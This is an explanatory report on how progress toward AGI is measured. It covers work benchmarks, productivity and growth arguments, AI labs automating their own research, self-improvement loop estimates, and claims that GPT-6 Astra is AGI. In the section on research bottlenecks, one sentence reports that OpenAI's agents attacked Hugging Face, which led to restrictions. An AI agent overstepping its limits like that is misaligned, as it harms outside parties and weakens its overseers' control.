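| GDPval | Documents and research in 44 occupations | 7 hours on average | An expert finds the AI's work as good or better | 47.6% | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours on average | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
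| OSWorld 2.0 | Long tasks across programs and websites | 1.6 hours (median) | Every checkpoint passed, or a share of them | 20.6% complete, 54.8% partial | 72.6% partial, on a subset (Astra) |

In the July results of the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer, so the results don't suggest that project length explains the low scores. This is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate from time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

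The type of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a text or an Office file, which language models produce best. The index leans towards video, sound and 3D design, partly because its evaluators had to be able to judge the result by looking or listening. Mazeika and colleagues also left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or a team. An AI could therefore score 100% on the index and still be worse than people at a lot of remote work.

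OSWorld 2.0 shows different weaknesses in agents, which forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. They rarely had trouble with clicking or coding. GDPval hardly tests for these weaknesses because it puts everything the model needs into one prompt.

None of the three is a random sample of economically valuable work, and averaging them wouldn't produce one. Low scores are more informative than high ones about whether a system meets the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work". A system that fails at five-sixths of the freelance projects doesn't outperform humans at that kind of work. A high score on GDPval shows only that a system can do the self-contained parts of 44 jobs.

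### From tasks to jobs

Suppose an assistant does 20 tasks a month and an AI does each one acceptably 85% of the time. If the failures are independent, the AI does all 20 acceptably in only about 4% of months (0.85 to the power of 20). An employer can have someone check everything to catch the failures, but then a person still does part of the job. Brand and Burnham expect roughly this outcome if AI saturates the current tests, with workers spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

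In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test counts whole jobs, and the fraction that machines can do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Despite its name, the test only requires that machines be able to do the jobs, so they could pass it before anyone was out of work.

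Counting whole jobs avoids the problem of tidy tasks, because a bookkeeper's job includes chasing the missing receipt. But the result still depends on when the list of jobs was made, as it does under the charter. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by comparing AI with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people retrained for. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without special training for the test, would probably have skills general enough to learn next year's jobs too. If that's right, the date of the list matters less the closer AI gets to doing all the work on it.

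In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. The AI would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could approve decisions, open the bank account and sign documents.

This tests many things the benchmarks leave out, such as dealing with people who have their own interests and adapting to a situation that keeps changing. The result is also easy to check on a bank statement, but it depends heavily on luck. If a company spends $100 million starting 1,000 such agents, one agent that reaches $1 million proves very little. The organisers would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. They would also need rules against fraud and spam, which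 can be profitable for a few months.

Competition could also make a more capable system fail a test that its predecessor had passed. The first AI that can find underpriced niches in online retail might make a fortune, but the niches disappear once thousands of sellers use the same model. Failure wouldn't show that a system was below human level either, because very few human entrepreneurs turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months.

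### What has changed inside firms

If AI were already doing much of the work in a trade, that trade should be producing more. Software is a good place to check because programmers took up AI early. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

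The pattern fits the idea that writing code was only one of the limits on programmers' output. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the result. A benchmark of programming tasks would measure the 180% increase but not whether it led to more releases or downloads. There are other possible reasons for the gap, since some of the extra code may improve existing products without leading to a separate release, and downloads depend on how much software people want, which doesn't double just because supply does.

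Companies' reported profits show a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in August that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey relies on managers' own estimates, and a company whose gain grew from 1% to 10% would count the same in both years. Competition can also pass savings on to customers without raising any company's profit. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful AI is, but it does count against the idea that AI already outperforms people at most paid work, because a company that could buy most of its labour more cheaply would probably notice an effect on its profit.

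### A tenfold rise in growth

Transformative AI requires a much bigger change than a rise in profits. Karnofsky defines it by comparing its effects to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but his definition doesn't include a way to measure them. One common threshold is a tenfold rise in economic growth, from the current 3% or so a year to about 30%. In a report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls growth above 30% a year "explosive".

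For an economy that grows at a rate *g*, the time it takes to double is:

years to double = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years (0.693 / 0.0296). At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 / 0.262). After a decade, the economy is a third larger at 3% growth and nearly 14 times as large at 30%.

A forecaster who used this threshold should apply it to the whole world, because a small country can reach it by other means. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 after it found oil. The growth should also last for several years, so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count. And GDP may not be a good measure of what AI provides. If legal advice that used to cost $500 becomes almost free, people get more advice, but their spending on it, which national accounts start from, may fall.

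### Could AI cause explosive growth?

The argument that it could starts from the standard economic assumption that twice as many workers with twice as many machines and buildings will produce about twice as much. Today, investment can double the machines but not the workers, since the population doesn't grow just because the economy does. Extra machines therefore add less and less, and long-run growth depends mostly on better technology. If AI could do everything that workers do, a company could buy more labour by buying more computers, so investment could double both the labour and the machines.

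The growth rate of the stock of capital is:

g = s × (Y / K) − d

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest, *Y/K* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. With invented but plausible figures for today of 25% investment, 33 cents of output per dollar and 5% wear, growth is about 3%. Investing more today would raise growth only for a while, because without extra workers each new dollar of capital produces less. If capital included AI workers, output per dollar would not fall as capital grew. If each dollar then produced a dollar a year and people invested 35% of output, growth would stay at 30%, or accelerate if the AI workers also invented better technology.

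All of this depends on the figure of a dollar a year, which nobody has observed. It requires AI and robots that can do all the work and are cheap to build. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence isn't justified. They were particularly unsure about regulation and physical bottlenecks.

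Bottlenecks are the objection economists press hardest. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve, however good we get at everything else. In an extreme case, the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. If AI takes over 80% of the work at no cost and all the workers move to the remaining 20%, five times as many people will be doing those tasks, so output can rise fivefold at most. If that happened over ten years, growth would average about 17% a year and then drop back. That would be exceptionally fast by historical standards but still below the threshold.

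Real economies are more flexible, since people can replace a scarce service with a plentiful one. But the example still shows why the last few tasks matter so much. If AI could do everything except physical work, robots, construction sites and power stations would limit how fast the economy could grow.

Economists who have published numerical forecasts mostly expect far less than this. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for just under 5% of the economy's work, cutting the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast in September 2025 that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

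These forecasts are mostly about a different technology from the one in the explosive-growth argument. Acemoglu took his list of affected tasks from a 2023 study of what language models could help with, while the explosive-growth argument assumes AI that can do nearly all work. Someone could consistently accept both, and expect small effects until AI can do almost everything and very large ones afterwards. Recent results give some reason to raise Acemoglu's inputs, since the best GDPval score has risen from 48% to 85% since he published. If companies could profitably use AI for 30% of all work at a saving of 40%, the same multiplication would give a gain of 12% over the decade. That would be very large by ordinary standards, but it would add only about one percentage point a year to growth, and reaching the tenfold threshold would take another 26 points.

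### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

Even a technology that can do the work may take decades to affect output. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and the big rise in manufacturing productivity came in the following decade.

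A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The building had to fit the shafts, so factories were often several storeys high, and machines stood wherever the belts could reach. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But that usually required a new building, and abandoning an old one that still worked made little sense.

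The software figures look a bit like the first stage. Companies have sped up the writing of code within organisations designed around slow programmers, and the code piles up waiting for review. If the comparison holds, the gains will come when companies rebuild the process around AI, and nobody knows yet what that looks like. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly argue that electricity, aircraft and computers needed changes in regulation, culture and procedure before they spread through the economy. They therefore treat growth and adoption figures as lagging indicators, and measure what models can do instead.

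AI may spread faster than electric motors did, both because software reaches users over the internet and because companies may need to reorganise less to use it. An agent that can work through the same screens as a human employee, including the old reimbursement website in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, lets a company keep its existing software. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on that benchmark, compared with 75 for Sol.

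Other obstacles remain even if software spreads quickly. Liability and licensing rules slow adoption in hospitals and law firms. Much of what employees know about their company isn't written down, so an agent can't read it. Data centres and power stations take years to build, as power stations did in Edison's time. These are reasons to expect a delay in any country with courts and building permits, though not necessarily one of forty years.

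The length of the delay also depends on how good the system is when companies get it. An AI that gets 85% of tasks right needs people working with it, and reorganizing those people takes time. An AI that could do the whole job, including asking questions and checking the work, could be used by a new company that has no old process to rebuild and could undercut its older competitors. Steam-powered factories had some protection from new rivals, who needed land, a building and machinery, but an accounting firm would have much less.

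## Would automating AI research count as arrival?

AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for customers, regulators or other organizations to adapt. AI research is therefore one of the first places where automation could appear, and some forecasters watch it more closely than any other kind of work. They reason that AI which speeds up its own development could make every later milestone arrive sooner, even while it is still poor at most other jobs.

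By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publishing figures on how much of their research AI did. The figures were high and had risen fast. But when outside researchers gave AI agents two open-ended research questions that summer, neither agent produced a paper worth publishing.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The best-known milestones are in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*.

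| Milestone | What the AI can do | What it needs beyond the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding work of a leading AI developer | Reliable engineering on large, messy projects |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, better than the best human researchers | Judgement about what to try and what the results mean |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the best human experts | The same level of skill outside AI research |
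| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans | A wide margin over the experts |

An automated coder would let a company do without its programmers, but people would still decide what to program. The forecasters call the ability to make those decisions well "research taste". Suppose a company has forty ideas for improving its model's memory and enough chips to test four at full scale. An automated coder could implement all forty in a morning, but that doesn't help much if nobody knows which four are worth testing.

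In the model, the time from the automated coder to superintelligence depends mainly on how fast AI acquires research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, set this rate at 3.0 and 2.1 respectively, in the model's units. When Lifland put his own value into Kokotajlo's version and changed nothing else, the time to superintelligence increased from one year to 1.75 years.

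Getting from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI requires much more breadth, because the AI has to match the best lawyers, doctors and historians too. It might do this by designing a better successor, but the successor could need data on legal or medical work that research talent can't produce. TED-AI would satisfy almost any definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, whereas an automated coder would satisfy hardly any. AI also doesn't have to reach these milestones in this order. It could outperform most office workers before it can do original research, in which case AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it might arrive before a superhuman AI researcher.

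METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures model depends far too much on time horizons. A single assumption about how they grow can shift the predicted arrival of the automated coder by 21 years. METR's alternative avoids this dependence, but it treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it is of little use for predicting what happens after AI takes over the research.

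### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set two milestones, an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman announced both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first milestone by its own measurements.

OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher would advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI behave as people intend) under human supervision. That is a lower standard than the superhuman AI researcher, which would not need supervision. It's also hard to check whether OpenAI has met its standard for an intern, because the definition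 gives no success rate. A system that finishes a three-day task one time in four arguably meets the definition, but it would be too unreliable to use as an intern.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June 2026, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. As eWeek points out, the figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the count.

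The success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July. However, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what the agents produce. People decide what to work on, which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system.

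### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Anthropic published its own measure on 17 September. It rates tasks on a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% had reached at least AL3.

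None of it had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which the AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's help.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore used its own product to rate that product's contribution to its research. No outsider has checked the result, though the company may well have done the work carefully.

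The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would be enough for them all to reach it within a few months. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the company is progressing.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have been trained to repeat the research. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data that no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to chips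 for experiments.

The graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. They liked the literature reviews, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a trend consistent with the agents' engineering work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later.

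The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped the ideas. The agent working on tables abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than four days left, and eventually wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders, and responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

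Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have encouraged the negative results. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, except that Sol used up its budget in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 properly because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and newer models have since come out.

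Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is better than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because choosing a good next step is easier than noticing on day two that the whole project needs to start again. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own model, while Kirgis and colleagues released their reviews and most of their logs for others to inspect.

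It's unclear how much this weakness would hold back an AI company. A lot of progress may come from improving well-defined numbers, such as how fast a model trains, and agents are already good at that. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their work is like this.

### Why ten times faster isn't ten times faster

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and the rest stays the same. A project that used to take 100 days now takes eight days for the part that AI speeds up and 20 for everything else. The total is 28 days, so the project goes about 3.6 times faster, not ten. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

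speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share goes.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, extending it to the remaining work saves far more time than making it faster. In the 28-day project, the work done without AI takes 20 days, or 71% of the time. This is one reason an automated coder might speed up research only modestly and a superhuman AI researcher much more.

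The rule also helps reconcile two of Anthropic's findings. Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, yet the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, finds no sustained twofold acceleration. If that 26% took no time at all and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, the other 74% would have to go about one and a half times as fast as well. (This treats the index as a share of working time, which may not be quite right.)

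Anthropic has already hit such a limit. Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The number of lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic itself says this overstates the productivity gain, The Decoder reports. Its staff estimate that they work about four times as fast.

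A shortage of chips may limit AI research more than a shortage of people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Agents can design a thousand experiments overnight, but the company has to wait for chips to run them. Safety measures can slow the work too. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training, and one type of training fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

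Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the process stays the same, but companies can change that process. They can let AI review code, or use better judgement to pick smaller, more informative experiments. OpenAI says one small bottleneck has largely gone away. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked agents instead, and one team has stopped holding them.

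### When the feedback loop would sustain itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that an explosion might not follow even if AI does all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

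They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any extra human researchers or chips, and their answer depends on three quantities multiplied together:

return on research × research gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return on research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Better algorithms here are methods that need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The paper uses estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return at about 1. It measures capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimates the last quantity at 6.5. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

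A model one point better than its predecessor would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The extra research would then improve algorithms enough to gain about one more point, and so on.

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had almost no demonstrable benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers now report working four times as fast, which is about 9% growth compounded 16 times. At that rate, each point eventually leads to a bit more than half a point, which leads to about a third of a point, and the effect fades. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up.

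The fourfold figure is probably too high, since engineers estimated it themselves and their labour is only one input to research. A lower figure would mean a weaker loop. But the 9% gain per point is an average, and the benefit seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is over the threshold.

Uncertainty about the return on research also weakens the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of ten times for the full set of methods that developers use. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. Lower estimates of algorithmic progress raise the threshold well above 15%. The calculation is therefore useful mainly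 for identifying what to measure, and it can't yet rule out an acceleration or show that one has begun.

Even if the loop did sustain itself, the acceleration might not last. AI could greatly improve some parts of training and then be held back by a part it can't improve. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. The authors call the likely result a "growth spurt".

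Revenue could prolong an acceleration in AI progress. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, and those relieve the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calculation because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. The acceleration could also fail for political reasons. They cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

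### Is it AGI?

Sarma and colleagues call AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who expect AGI to arrive late should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By then it may be late to start planning, because the automation happens inside companies and the public may see little of it until a much better model appears.

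Some of the people doing the work are also worried. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, a term Anthropic uses for AI that builds its own successor without human help.

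The case against counting automated AI research as the arrival of AGI is that AI research is only one occupation. Automating it would meet a definition based on research automation, but not the one in OpenAI's charter, because AI researchers do a tiny share of the world's paid work. AI research also suits AI unusually well, because software can often check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid progress in programming, mathematics and similar fields and slow progress in messier work.

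The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) took a more cynical view, joking on his blog that recursive self-improvement seems to be OpenAI's "new AGI". A company that can't show its systems outperform people at most paid work could instead announce an automated researcher, using its own definition and measurements.

The critics are right that automating AI research wouldn't itself count as AGI, but it could still affect when AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is ten years away at the current rate of progress. If automated research tripled the rate for every ability that AGI needs, the wait would shrink to a little over three years, but if it only made AI better at coding and mathematics, the wait would still be ten. A forecaster could tell which is happening by checking whether AI also starts improving faster at work that is hard to score automatically, such as the freelance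 projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Outside checks on the companies' figures would also help. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics, Raj reports, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. Sarma and colleagues warn that no company wants to be the only one sharing such information. Companies could easily publish the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI agents, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this from any company.

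## Has AGI already arrived, and who could declare it?

Some researchers think AGI has existed since 2023 or earlier, and in September 2026 the president of OpenAI said he personally thought it was here. Their critics mostly accept that current systems can do remarkable things, but think AGI also requires something these systems lack, such as lasting memory, reliability, efficient learning or originality. Nobody has the authority to settle the argument. Until April 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft included a way to declare AGI, with a lot of money at stake, but they removed it before anyone used it.

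### General, but not very good

The best-known early case that AGI had arrived was *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University. They compared that year's chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that many people regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its operators could set it up for almost any calculation, so it belongs with modern computers rather than the special-purpose machines before it.

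Agüera y Arcas repeated the argument in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He distinguishes generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely express themselves. He also thinks predicting the next word is an unusual task, because a model has to learn a great deal about the world to do it well. A model trained only to predict text can therefore do many things nobody trained it to do, and there is no fixed list of what people can ask of it.

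Language doesn't have this role in people. Some patients with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are different because nobody can cleanly separate their linguistic abilities from their reasoning.

His first premise has some precedent. The book that popularized the term AGI didn't require human-level skill, and the Levels of AGI framework rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" in 2023. The open-ended list is the weaker part of his argument. In 2023, ChatGPT usually got the answer wrong when asked to multiply two ten-digit numbers without external tools. To count as general, a system has to succeed at a reasonable share of what people ask, and he doesn't specify how large a share. If roughly matching an unskilled person is enough, AGI arrived by 2023, and people who forecast it for 2030 must be predicting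 something else.

### As intelligent as one person

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) set a higher standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in the journal Nature, and argued that current language models meet it. Their argument has three premises:

- General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of ability, as an ordinary individual does. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superiority to people.
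- We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way.
- Language models now hold convincing conversations, solve olympiad mathematics problems and help with research, which is more than we ask of most people before calling them intelligent.

The first premise is hard to reject, because many proposed standards for AGI would exclude most of humanity. Lasting memory is one proposed standard. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and hardly anyone would say he lacked general intelligence. If he had it, a language model's poor memory doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

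But no company would have put Molaison in charge of a months-long project. The argument supports the claim that AGI has arrived under a definition based on cognition, but it doesn't show that AI can take over most paid work, as the definition in OpenAI's charter requires.

The second premise is less secure, because a model can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks test and zero for storing memories. Impressive performance on a task is good evidence that a model can do that task, but it is weaker evidence of other abilities than it would be in a person.

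### What Brockman said on 3 September

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but now believed it had come in pieces. He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date its creation to "about this time", and said "it might be about this model".

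When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Greg Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Android Authority quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he left it to readers to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified. His last words at the briefing were "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried (2026) used in the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

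Brockman therefore gave his own opinion and declined to declare AGI on the company's behalf. He didn't commit to a definition either, though he called computer use a particularly important part of what was new. He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said he thought Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about public opinion, which a survey could test.

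OpenAI was more cautious about AGI in its written materials. Its launch post calls Astra the most intelligent and aligned model in the world, but uses "AGI" only in the names of the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The safety overview describes Astra as the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed. The closest thing to a claim of generality is a line in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum: "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you."

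The results in OpenAI's launch post don't support that line. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business workflows across several applications. The post also reports that on the launch version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, its predecessor Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 65.7. If AGI depends on overall ability, it is hard to explain from these figures why Astra should be the first AGI and Fable 5.1 shouldn't. Brockman could answer that the index misses what changed most, such as Astra's skill at operating software and its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

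Information Age quotes Altman calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", a remark from a podcast interview released on 1 September, according to Sources' *Trailer*. The remark is largely consistent with what Brockman said two days later, though the two seem opposed, because an executive can welcome reporters to the AGI era without much risk if the declaration has no consequences. The following Monday, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Information Age notes that Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

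### What the critics think is missing

Toby Walsh, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that Astra has every human cognitive ability. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His argument relies on a definition like Hassabis's, under which one ordinary failure is enough to reject a claim of AGI. Chen and colleagues could reply that plenty of intelligent adults can't do things that some eight-year-olds can, such as speak Cantonese. Walsh's case is stronger if Astra fails at things that nearly every child can do.

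Rebecca Johnson, the AI evaluation specialist, rejects the claim for a different reason. She thinks no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. But that makes it equally hard to show that Astra is not AGI.

#### Continual learning

In 2025 Altman thought that an AGI should keep learning after its release. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need a language model that learns continuously, or whether a model that writes things down would be enough. Brockman considers this a detail. He thinks the real question is whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and he was surprised by how well a simple scratchpad of notes had worked.

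Astra has such a scratchpad in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When a session contains more text than the model can handle at once, Astra can consult its notes and search earlier parts of the session. At launch the feature was experimental, and users had to switch it on.

Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier a client refuses to use, but it's less clear that they work for skills. An apprentice carpenter who forgot every day's practice but kept an excellent diary would probably not become a good carpenter. A fairly simple test of Brockman's view would be to give the system a month of work in an unfamiliar trade and see whether it does the job better in the fourth week than in the first. If it does, it shouldn't matter whether the memories are in the model or in a text file.

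#### Reliability

Gary Marcus has long criticised language models for being unreliable. Three of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage explicitly rule out errors, such as made-up cases in a legal brief. His standard is closer to a definition of AGI based on paid work than to one based on cognition, because a lawyer who invents one case in every twenty may be highly intelligent but will still lose her licence.

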